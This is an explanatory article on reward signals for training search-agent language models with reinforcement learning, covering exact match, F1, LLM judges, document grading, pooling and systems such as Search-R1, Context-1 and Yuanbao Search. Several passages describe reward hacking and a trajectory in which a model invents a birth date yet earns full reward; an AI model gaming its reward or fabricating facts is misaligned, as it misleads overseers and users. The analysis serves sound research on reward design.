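# Reward signals for language models that search: LLM judges, retrieved documents and reinforcement learning

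## How language models are trained to search

A language model answers from what it learned during training. Its knowledge stops at a certain date, and when it lacks the knowledge to answer, it often writes fluent but false answers. The simplest remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever uses the question to fetch a few passages from a corpus or the web and adds them to the model's context before the model writes its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as retrieving once and generating once. This is enough when the question contains the words needed to find the answer, but it works badly when the result of one lookup determines what to look up next.

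A search agent is a language model that issues its own queries, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, queries, retrieved documents and final output. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a trajectory for the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The model searches for the fragrance, learns that it belongs to Britney Spears, searches for her birthplace, runs one more search to confirm it, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". A model trained similarly but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

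Developers can obtain some of this behaviour by prompting a model or by fine-tuning it on example trajectories. However, prompted workflows don't adapt to the question, and good example trajectories are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning needs neither a fixed workflow nor example trajectories. The model being trained, called the policy, makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more probable. Training therefore depends entirely on the score, called the reward, but many of the questions people ask search engines have no answer key from which to compute it. Most published experiments use open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, so a result for one model, data set and scoring method may not carry over to another.

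### One training step

Search-R1, published in March 2025, is a convenient base case because its reward is simple. Jin and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA data sets, each paired with a reference answer (a known correct answer). The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the retriever returned three passages per query.

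A training step begins with sampling. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer inside separate pairs of tags. When the model closes a query, the software pauses generation, runs the search, inserts the retrieved passages into the text and lets the model continue. If the model finishes a turn with neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a note that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink. The trajectory ends when the model answers or has taken four actions.

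Next comes the score. Search-R1 uses exact match, which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines formally for a final answer *a* and a set 𝒜 of accepted answers:

$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(a) = \mathrm{norm}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here "norm" cleans up the text, for example by lowercasing it and removing punctuation. This is an outcome reward, which the program computes once, from the final output. Search-R1 gives no separate reward for a good search query or for using the tags correctly.

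A raw reward of 1 does not yet say how strongly to reinforce an attempt, since on an easy question nearly every attempt earns 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, handles this by sampling a group of *G* trajectories for the same question and comparing them with one another. The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

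$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose that four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the update makes the two successful trajectories more likely and the two failures less likely. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A rare success therefore gets more weight, which is desirable on hard questions, but the division also inflates the weight of any question on which the attempts barely differ. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions with mostly wrong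 attempts and a few right ones would then get less weight, and the model may have the most to learn from those questions.

If all four attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations add a small constant to stabilise it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so the advantage is zero rather than undefined. The reward gives the model nothing to learn from on that question, and the searches are wasted. The same happens when all four attempts succeed. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, samples extra questions and discards those on which the attempts are all right or all wrong. This keeps groups with zero advantage out of the update, but it does not help the model with a question it never gets right.

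The update works token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated the trajectory, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping keeps the update small. In Search-R1, once the probability of a token in a good trajectory has risen by 20%, raising it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty, the KL term, keeps the policy close to the starting model. In the plain form of GRPO, every token in a trajectory receives the same advantage, so the update pushes the probabilities of a sensible first query, a redundant second one and a botched answer in the same direction.

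Much of a search trajectory consists of retrieved passages that the model did not write. If the update covered them, a positive advantage would train the model to produce that text and a negative one would train it not to, and neither would teach it to search well. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude the retrieved tokens from the loss (the quantity that training minimises), a technique called loss masking. Their 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average exact match of 0.431 with loss masking and 0.343 without it.

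These averages cover seven question-answering benchmarks. Three (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) contain general factual questions, and four (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle) contain questions that require chaining several facts. Ordinary RAG with the same retriever and model size scored 0.304, and reinforcement learning without search scored 0.276. Removing the masking therefore eliminates more than two thirds of the lead over RAG. At 3 billion parameters the gain was smaller, from 0.270 for RAG to 0.325 for the better of the two trained models. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) could not fully reproduce the headline figure, reaching 0.403 at 7 billion parameters. That is still well above the RAG score, so the effect is real but somewhat smaller than first reported.

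The headline figures come from PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward to come and uses this prediction, in place of a group average, as the point of comparison. Jin and colleagues also ran GRPO with groups of five. It learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, and the 7-billion-parameter base model ended at 0.350. Xu and colleagues also found GRPO the least stable of the algorithms they tried. On final accuracy the choice mattered less: an equal-weight average of their seven benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B gives 0.425 for REINFORCE, a simpler method with no such comparison, and 0.422 for both PPO and GRPO. (The averages printed in the paper, 0.437, 0.422 and 0.433, do not weight the benchmarks in the same way from row to row.)

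### What exact match gets wrong

Jin and colleagues list a failure on a question about the title of Weezer's debut album. The model searched once, and the first passage said that the band's self-titled debut was "often referred to as 'The Blue Album'". The model answered "Weezer", which is the album's title, but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the reward was zero. During training, a zero like this would also count against the search query, even though the query was good.

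A softer string comparison helps only with near misses. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines the F1 score over the sets of words in the answer and the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). "Blue Album" would have precision 1 and recall 2/3, so it would get an F1 of 0.8 instead of the 0 that exact match gives. "Weezer" would still get 0. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared around the same time as Search-R1, trained on F1 together with a reward for correct format.

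More generous scoring does not automatically train a better model either. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding F1 gave a lower average score than rewarding exact match, even when measured by F1 (0.471 against 0.496). The F1 runs collapsed because the model stopped answering, which they attribute to missing and wrong answers both earning zero. This explanation seems incomplete, since the same is true of exact match and those runs held up better. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for omitting the search and another for omitting the answer fixed the problem, and F1 training then outperformed exact match.

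How many correct answers does exact match reject? Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, scored the same systems twice on the seven benchmarks, by exact match and with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, that was meant to credit correct answers in other words. The averages, in per cent, are these:

| System | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, model's verdict | Qwen3-8B, exact match | Qwen3-8B, model's verdict |
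|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 30.3 | 39.4 | 30.7 | 40.2 |
| Search-R1 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 | 55.8 |
| s3 | 14.0 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 48.8 |

For RAG and Search-R1, exact match and the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b differ by about ten points, and Search-R1 leads RAG by much the same margin on either measure. With Qwen2.5-7B, s3 trails Search-R1 by more than 25 points on exact match but by only 0.1 on the model's verdicts. s3 trains only the searching model and leaves the answering model frozen, so the answering model never learns to give the short answers used in benchmarks. A policy trained on exact match evidently learns, in part, how to phrase its answers. The verdicts may contain errors, but random errors would be unlikely to produce a gap between the two measures of 35 points for s3 and 9 for the others. These results don't show how well s3 works as its developers intended, because Park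 and colleagues retrained it with exact match in place of its own correctness check and saw little improvement during training.

Exact match also errs in the other direction by rewarding correct answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The question "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" has two possible answers, so a random guess gets the full reward half the time. In the trajectory that Jin and colleagues print for this question, the passages as shown give a date of birth for Henry but not for Hoyer. The model wrote down a date for Hoyer anyway, compared the two and answered correctly. It would have received the same reward whether it remembered the date or made it up, because exact match checks only the final answer.

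### Questions without an answer key

All this concerns questions that somebody has already answered. Outside the benchmarks, verification can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Some questions have no reference answer. If a user asks what a regulator decided last week, no one may have written one, so exact match and F1 have nothing to compare the model's answer with. A question may also lack gold documents, which are documents labelled in advance as the ones a search should find. Search-R1 doesn't need them because it grades only the answer, but methods such as ConvSearch-R1 do. Lin and colleagues describe ConvSearch-R1 as training a model to rewrite queries, with a larger reward the higher the gold passages rank in the results. Other questions have many acceptable answers, so even if a reference answer exists, similarity to it is a poor guide to quality.

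*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to browse the web through Bing and write paragraph-length answers, with citations, to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and a reward model was trained on these to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning against the reward model improved the answers, but less than sampling 64 answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Human raters preferred the largest model's answers, chosen in this way, to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A policy rewarded for resembling the top-voted answers would therefore have learned to imitate text that raters usually liked less, which illustrates the problem with using reference answers to reward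 answers to open questions.

Human comparisons are slow to collect. An LLM judge takes over the work: it is a language model, prompted or trained to grade another model's documents, steps or text. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) writes the reward for an output *o* to a question *q* as an average over a set 𝒞 of criteria, where φ is the judge's score on one of them:

$$R(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\,[\,\phi(o, q, c)\,]$$

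Unlike exact match, this formula does not take the accepted answers as an input, so in principle a judge can grade an answer to a question that nobody has answered before.

In GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every attempt does no harm. Ranking two attempts at the same question in the wrong order does cause harm, because the update then reinforces the worse one. GRPO can also magnify small differences between rewards. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 give practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, even if the difference of 0.01 is noise.

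A further danger is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Every reward is a stand-in for some goal, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers did not foresee. Jin and colleagues chose not to train a neural reward model partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward, and partly because of the extra computation. WebGPT used a KL penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising its reward model. Exact match can also reward the wrong behaviour, as the lucky guess on a two-way question shows, but it is not affected by fluent prose, which may sway an LLM judge. A common way to check whether gains are real is to score the policy with a held-out judge that plays no part in the reward.

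### Where a reward can attach

Different parts of a trajectory can be rewarded. A judge can grade the retrieved documents for relevance (whether they are about the question) or utility (whether they help answer it). A program can measure how the documents affect the answer by having a model answer from them and checking the result. A step reward applies to a single round of reasoning and search. This reduces a problem with GRPO, which otherwise treats a good query and a bad answer alike. The final text can be scored as a whole, either by string comparison or by a judge with a rubric (a weighted list of criteria written for one question). If the text cites sources, the reward can depend on whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

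Readers cannot tell which labels a method needs from where it applies the reward or from whether its description mentions a "judge". *SearchGym* (2026) describes its evaluation as "LLM-as-a-Judge", but its judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, checks answers against a known correct one, and the training reward is F1. Park and colleagues reward their searching model for finding sufficient evidence, but in their experiments evidence counts as sufficient if a document contains the reference answer as a string or if the generated answer matches it. In R-Search, one of the methods in the survey by Lin and colleagues, a separate model answers from the retrieved evidence, and the policy's reward is based on the F1 of that answer. All three methods need a reference answer for every question they score, but none needs gold documents.

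## Grading the retrieved documents

Search-R1 rewards a search based only on the answer that follows it. A more direct approach is to grade the retrieved documents. A judge reads each document alongside the question and grades it, and a formula combines the grades into one number for the trajectory. If the judge grades documents during training, the developer needs neither a reference answer nor gold documents.

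### One question and one passage

The prompts for this job come from the evaluation of search engines. The organisers of TREC, an American series of retrieval evaluations, have long paid people to read passages and grade them. Researchers at Microsoft Bing reported that language models could do the same work, but they released no software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt the method as an open toolkit. Their prompt contains one query and one passage and asks for a whole number:

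- 0 if the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1 if it seems related but does not answer the query
- 2 if it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

The prompt then breaks the task into steps, telling the model to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these aspects to reach a final score. The model replies with only scores, not reasoning, in a fixed format such as "final score: 2" that a program can read. Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o with the temperature at 0, which removes most of the randomness from its replies. A training run needs a cheaper judge, and *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) applies the same prompt, word for word, to other large models and to smaller open ones.

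Although the method is named for relevance, its scale measures utility from 2 upward, because a passage must at least partly answer the question to get a 2. The prompt is slightly inconsistent about this. An additional instruction reserves 3 for a passage that "only and entirely refers to the topic", so a passage wholly about the topic that lacks the answer would get 1 by the definitions and 3 by the instruction. The judge also has no reference answer and sees only the passage's text, so a passage with a confidently stated false answer can get a 3.

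Passages are also hard to grade separately when a question requires combining several facts. In the Search-R1 example about the fragrance Curious, one passage links the fragrance to Britney Spears and another gives her birthplace. Under a literal reading of the scale, the first passage gets a 1 because it names no city. The second might get a 3 or a 0, depending on whether the judge can connect Spears to Curious without the first passage. The model needed both passages, but a judge can't determine that when it sees only one at a time.

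### Asking for quotes

Chroma (2026), a company that makes a database for search, considers it unreliable to ask a model whether a document is relevant, so it had a model quote evidence instead when it built the training data for its search agent, Context-1. Each training task consists of clues, a question, an answer and the documents that support them. For each supporting document, a language model copies out passages from the document and the parts of the clues that they support. A program then checks that the quoted passages occur in the document, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Chroma discards the task if any supporting document has no matching quotes or if no document contains the answer.

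One task asks when a certain building in a European capital was inaugurated. The model quoted "The Regency Synagogue was inaugurated on 20 September 1878", and the program could confirm that the sentence was in the retrieved document. An UMBRELA-style grade includes no quotation to check. A judge that gets a passage wrong, or supplies the answer from its training instead of the passage, still returns a number in the correct format.

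The string comparison rules out invented quotes, but it can't show that a genuine quote supports the clue. In the same task, the clues describe a religious community that gained official recognition in the early 1830s. The matching quote mentions Belgium's independence and a constitution that guaranteed freedom of worship. Whether freedom of worship amounts to official recognition is still a matter of judgement. Chroma had people check samples of these pairs of clues and quotes, which is much faster than reading whole documents, and they agreed with the model more than 80% of the time.

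Chroma ran this check before training and did not use it as the reward. A developer could also run it during training, using the parts of the user's question instead of the clues. The judge would have to write more for each document, but a program would do part of the checking.

### From grades to a reward

The simplest way to combine the grades is to reduce them to yes or no. Upadhyay and colleagues do this for one of their comparisons by counting 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant. Let *D* be the set of documents that the policy returns and *R* the set of all relevant documents in the corpus. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, recall is the share of the relevant documents that the policy returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

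$$P = \frac{|D \cap R|}{|D|}, \qquad \mathrm{Rec} = \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,P\,\mathrm{Rec}}{P + \mathrm{Rec}} = \frac{2\,|D \cap R|}{|D| + |R|}$$

This F1 compares documents, not the words of an answer. Suppose that the corpus holds five relevant documents and two attempts return different lists:

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 20 documents, including all 5 relevant ones | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
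| Returns 4 documents, of which 3 are relevant | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A recall reward reinforces the long list, and the easiest way to score well on it is to return every document the search turned up. A precision reward reinforces the short list, and the easiest way to score well is to return only the safest document. Under F1, adding a document raises the expected score if its chance of being relevant is more than half the current F1. The attempt with an F1 of 0.67 should therefore add any document with a better than one-in-three chance. F1 thus rewards moderate risk-taking, but a policy should be more selective as its score rises.

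None of these measures takes account of order, or of the difference between a 2 and a 3. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does both. It adds up the grades *g* of the first *k* documents, divides each by a number that grows with its rank, and compares the total with that of the best possible ranking:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the ideal ranking}}$$

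In the earlier four-document list, each relevant document gets a grade of 1 and the irrelevant one gets 0. If the irrelevant document comes last, nDCG@5 is 0.72. If it comes first, nDCG@5 falls to 0.53, although precision and recall don't change. The measure rewards putting the best documents at the top but doesn't penalise adding irrelevant ones at the bottom, so a list of 20 that opens with all five relevant documents scores a perfect 1.

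DeepRetrieval, a 3-billion-parameter model, learned to write search queries from retrieval metrics of this kind. Its developers report that it outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 11 of 13 data sets, though on some benchmarks it barely improved on the retriever it sent queries to. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that search-only metrics such as nDCG don't measure whether the documents help the model that answers from them.

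### When nobody knows how many relevant documents exist

A judge can compute precision for any list by reading only the documents in it. Recall also requires |*R*|, the number of relevant documents in the whole corpus, which is unknown on the open web. F1 requires |*R*| too, and nDCG also depends on documents outside the list, because its ideal ranking has to include the best ones that the policy missed.

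Search evaluations get around this by pooling. The organisers collect the top results of many different systems, have people judge them, and treat every document outside this pool as irrelevant. A training run could pool documents within a GRPO group. The pool for a question would contain every document the judge graded as relevant in any attempt, and each attempt's recall would be the fraction of the pool that it found. If four attempts find the relevant documents {a, b}, {b, c}, {a} and none, the pool is {a, b, c} and the recalls are 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

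Suppose the corpus holds five relevant documents, so the true recalls are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The pooled values are all too high by the same factor, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. If the reward is recall alone, the unknown total doesn't matter, and the developer could drop the pool and count the relevant documents in each attempt.

With F1, the total number of relevant documents does matter. In the example above, the short list beats the long one by 0.67 to 0.40 if there are five relevant documents. If there are 20, both lists get 0.25, and if there are 50, the long list wins by 0.14 to 0.11. Training would therefore reinforce the wrong attempt if the pool contained only five of 50 relevant documents. Small pools are a danger in training because all the attempts come from one policy and tend to issue similar queries. The TREC evaluations that Upadhyay and colleagues used drew on between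 35 and 62 submitted runs a year, and even human judgements collected on that scale are incomplete. Pooling also can't penalise attempts for missing a document that they all miss, and every irrelevant document that the judge marks as relevant inflates the total.

Chroma's Context-1 and Yuanbao Search, the two training systems described in most detail below, do not pool documents across attempts. Context-1 uses labels fixed before training starts, and Yuanbao Search counts criteria instead of documents.

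### Documents seen and documents returned

In March 2026, Chroma released Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. It returns a ranked list of documents to another model, which answers the question. Chroma generated more than 8,000 tasks by having an agent collect documents and then write a question that they answer, so the gold documents are known from the start. For patents, the labels come from examiners, who cite earlier patents when they reject a claim.

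Working backwards does not guarantee complete labels. In company filings, Chroma found that 67% of 17,064 clues had support in more than one place, so it searched for the other passages. For some data sets, it also counts facts instead of documents. A fact counts as found if the model returns any passage that contains it.

Context-1 can search, look for text patterns, read a document, and remove passages from its context to make room for more. A document can therefore turn up in a search and still be missing from the final list. Chroma measures recall both for the final list and for the whole search. Output recall is the share of gold documents in the final list, and trajectory recall is the share that the model came across at any point, including those it later removed. A model that sees all five gold documents but returns only three has a trajectory recall of 1 and an output recall of 0.6,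 so it lost the two missing documents in selection rather than in search.

Both kinds of recall enter the reward:

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| F-score of the returned documents | Weights recall 16 times as heavily as precision at first, later 4 times |
| Trajectory recall | Gives credit for gold documents seen during the search |
| Answer bonus | Adds 1.0 if a returned passage contains the final answer |
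| Pruning penalty | Subtracts 0.1 for each consecutive removal call beyond three, up to 0.5 |
| Length penalty | Rises from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128 turns |

A minimum value also keeps the reward for every trajectory that finishes without an error above that of the failed ones. According to Chroma, a model trained without the trajectory term can settle into stopping after one or two broad searches. Without the bonus, it can learn to collect documents that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. The bonus is as large as the highest possible F-score, so finding the answer counts for at least as much as finding all the supporting evidence. Chroma chose this size on the grounds that many users don't need every clue verified.

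The two attempts from the earlier table show what the changing weight does. With a weight *w* on recall, the score becomes

$$F = \frac{(1+w)\,P\,\mathrm{Rec}}{w\,P + \mathrm{Rec}}$$

Early in training, at *w* = 16, the list of 20 documents scores 0.85 and the list of four scores 0.61. By the end, at *w* = 4, both score exactly 0.625. Chroma never goes as far as ordinary F1, which would score the short list higher. It argues that the answering model can ignore an irrelevant document but can't recover a missing one.

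Before reinforcement learning, Chroma fine-tuned the model on trajectories from larger models such as Kimi K2.5. Each reinforcement learning step then used 128 questions with eight attempts each. Chroma trained with CISPO, a variant of GRPO that it found better at keeping the policy from becoming too repetitive, and discarded groups in which all eight attempts earned the same reward. A judge that graded ten documents for each of the 1,024 attempts in a step would make up to 10,240 calls, which is a practical reason to prepare labels in advance.

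Chroma reports these averages:

| | Trajectory recall | Output recall | F1 | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.640 | 0.361 | 0.307 | 0.541 |
| Context-1 | 0.739 | 0.641 | 0.487 | 0.798 |

Trajectory recall rose by 0.10 and output recall by 0.28. The ratio of output recall to trajectory recall shows that the untrained model returned about 56% of the gold documents it had seen, and Context-1 about 87%. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the right documents rather than finding new ones. The F1 of 0.487 suggests a precision of only about 0.4, as expected from a reward that favours recall throughout. This estimate is rough because an average of F1 scores is not the F1 of the averages.

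These figures compare the original model with the finished one, so they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it. The fine-tuning may account for much of the difference, since Chroma had excluded example trajectories that found the documents but failed to return them. The figures also don't show how much each term of the reward contributed.

Chroma also claims that Context-1 matches much larger models, but this holds mainly for a version that runs the model four times and merges the lists. On Chroma's own web tasks, a single run scores 0.88, four merged runs 0.97 and GPT-5.2 0.95. On its finance tasks, the scores are 0.64, 0.82 and 0.65. The larger models worked within a tight context limit in this comparison. With 200,000 tokens and no need to remove passages, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99 on the web tasks and 0.90 on the finance tasks. The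 result on emails, which Chroma left out of training, is more persuasive. A single run of Context-1 scored 0.92 on them, compared with 0.75 for gpt-oss-20b.

Chroma suggests that a model might be more precise if it had to add each document to its output deliberately. *Harness-1* (2026) partly implements this idea. Its search agent, also with 20 billion parameters, keeps a list of selected documents, tagged by importance, outside its context. At each step it can add, remove, promote or demote entries, though the surrounding software puts some documents on the list at the start. *Harness-1* reports better retrieval and more accurate answers across eight benchmarks, and it names incentives that preserve diversity as one of three requirements for training such an agent.

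Other developers mainly reward recall. T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) presents a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 3 billion parameters active per token, that T-Tech fine-tuned and then trained with "a pure recall reward". T-Tech reports a Recall@10 of 61.3 for three merged runs. Recall@10 counts only the first ten documents, so returning more does not raise the score. Without such a limit, a model can maximise a recall reward by returning every document.

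SID-1, from the start-up SID, is older than Context-1 and was the first model built specifically for search, according to softwaredoug's *the new agentic search models* (2026), a practitioner's blog post. It takes a question, search tools and a data set, and returns a ranked list of documents, according to *SID 1*, a product page from the hosting company Baseten. *Your RAG stack has about a year left*, a newsletter from Machine Learning at Scale, relays SID's own claims about the model's training and performance. SID trained Qwen3-14B end to end with reinforcement learning and reports a recall of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for ordinary retrieval with a reranker (a model that reorders the results). It also reports taking 6 seconds per question, compared with 144 for GPT-5.1. Recall doesn't measure how many irrelevant documents the model also returned.

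### When the judge grades during training

Without gold documents, a judge has to do the grading while the model trains. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use the advanced operators of a web search engine, such as restrictions to one site or to recent pages. They describe their "retrieval-precision reward" as an evaluation of the retrieved content. By its formula, however, the judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) receives the reference answer and the policy's response. It returns one yes-or-no verdict *z* on whether the answer is correct and another, *c*, on whether the search operators helped. With the word-overlap F1 of the answer, the reward is

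$$0.4\,z + 0.2\,c + 0.4\,F_1$$

No term in the reward grades a document, and the method requires a reference answer. If the expression is zero, the policy still gets 0.1 for using an operator. This bonus is small, but if only one of four failed attempts used an operator, GRPO gives that attempt the same advantage as a single correct answer among three wrong ones. This may help explain why operators appeared in more than 75% of queries when Dai and colleagues rewarded their use and in under 10% when they did not.

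Adding the judge's verdicts raised answer F1 from 64.6 to 73.1 on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and from 50.6 to 55.1 on HotpotQA. F1 fell by more than a point on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Since the verdicts on the answer and on the operators were introduced at the same time, the gains may come entirely from better grading of answers.

A judge does read the documents in Yuanbao Search, an AI search engine owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, give each question a rubric. It lists what the documents should provide between them, with a weight *c* for each item, and what they should avoid, with a deduction η for each defect. In simplified form, the score of a set *D* is

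$$S(D) = \sum_i c_i\,[\,D \text{ provides item } i\,] \;-\; \sum_j \eta_j\,[\,\text{a document in } D \text{ has defect } j\,]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For a question about the performance and price of an iPad, a document with benchmark results and another with prices complete each other. A second document with the same benchmark results adds nothing. A judge that grades documents one at a time would give that second document the same high grade as the first. The rubric also removes the problem of the unknown total, because the highest possible score is the sum of the weights, however many relevant documents the web contains.

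The rubric's items come from answers that ChatGPT, Claude and GLM each write with the help of live web searches. A language model extracts candidate criteria from these answers and merges them. It then makes the criteria more specific by reading the top 15 documents that Yuanbao's existing system retrieves, and checks figures, names and time-sensitive claims against search results. A fact that appears in none of the answers and none of the 15 documents won't be in the rubric. Pooling has the same blind spot, although three models with several search engines probably miss less than one policy does.

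The policy is a Qwen3-8B model that picks three to eight documents from about twenty. Unlike a search agent, it issues no queries. For each question it picks eight sets of documents, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores each set against the rubric. Lu and colleagues apply the usual GRPO update to sets that score above the group's average. For the others, they train the model to imitate the best set in the group, because a negative advantage would discourage it from picking any document in a poor set, including the good ones.

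Retrievers and rankers need a grade for each document because they have to score huge numbers of documents independently. A Qwen3-4B model is given the rubric and grades each document from 0 to 3. A document gets a 3 if it covers all the heavily weighted items and has none of the listed defects. A single defect lowers the grade to 0, even if the document contains the answer. An outdated price list would therefore be graded as harmful on this scale, but as a perfect match for the question on UMBRELA's. As with UMBRELA, a document graded 2 or higher counts as a positive example.

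In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), a judge checks some criteria against the whole selection and others against each document. The program averages the per-document scores over the selected documents and combines them with the whole-selection scores in a single reward. The average behaves much like precision. If three documents score 3, 3 and 2, dropping the last one raises the average, even if it was the only source for part of the answer. Only the criteria for the whole selection can discourage this. Output that the program can't parse receives a reward of −1.

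The rubric made Yuanbao's judge more reliable. When comparing two document sets, the judge agreed with people on 79.3% of the pairs with the rubric and 68.7% without it. Removing the list of defects lowered agreement the most, to 72.8%, whereas giving all criteria the same weight lowered it by only 0.3 points.

The benefit of reinforcement learning is harder to see. On a ten-point scale for utility, Yuanbao's previous selector scored 9.45. A model that only imitated a stronger teacher reached 9.70, GRPO reached 9.68, and GRPO combined with imitation of the best selection reached 9.73. All these scores come from the judge that also supplied the reward, so they can't show whether the policy has merely learned what that judge scores highly. Tencent's test on live traffic is more independent because people compared the answers without knowing which system had written them, though Tencent ran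 the test itself. For the new selector, better answers outnumbered worse ones by 4.82% of all comparisons, and for the complete new pipeline by 8.52%. The previous selector had learned from clicks and other user feedback, so the 4.82% reflects the combined effect of switching to rubrics, imitating a teacher and using reinforcement learning. The offline scores suggest that reinforcement learning contributed least.

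## Scoring documents by how much they improve the answer

A judge's grade predicts how useful a document will be. A more direct test is to give the documents to a language model, the generator, and see whether its answer improves. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* that, for the question "Who discovered penicillin?", a reranker might prefer a long historical article when a short timeline entry would help the generator more.

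### Gain Beyond RAG

In s3, which Jiang and colleagues released in May 2025, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) searches for and selects documents, and a frozen generator (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during training) answers from them.

Each trajectory starts with the user's question as the first query, as in ordinary RAG. The policy marks the useful documents among the results, then writes another query or stops. In the main configuration, it receives eight documents per search, keeps at most three and has three turns. Only the documents it keeps reach the generator.

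The reward compares two answers. Let 𝒢 be the generator, *A* the reference answer, *D*<sub>s3</sub> the documents the policy kept and *D*<sub>RAG</sub> the top three results for the question alone. The reward, Gain Beyond RAG, is

$$\mathrm{GBR}(Q) = \mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{G}(Q, D_{\mathrm{s3}}), A\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{G}(Q, D_{\mathrm{RAG}}), A\big)$$

Accuracy is either 0 or 1. A program first checks whether the response contains the reference answer word for word. If it doesn't, a language model decides whether the response contains the answer in another form, such as "twenty-five" for "25". The word-for-word check would accept "not true" as a match for "true", so Jiang and colleagues removed yes/no and true/false questions from the training set.

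Suppose the question is who the 44th president of the United States was, and ordinary retrieval already leads the generator to answer "Barack Obama". The second term is then 1, so the policy cannot earn a positive reward on this question. If it also finds good documents, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If its documents mislead the generator, the reward is 0 − 1 = −1.

Jiang and colleagues therefore computed the second term in advance and trained only on questions where it was 0, which cut the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. For these questions, the reward is whether the generator answers correctly from the policy's documents, so the comparison with ordinary retrieval affects only which questions are used for training. With GRPO, the subtraction would make no difference even without this filter, because it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount.

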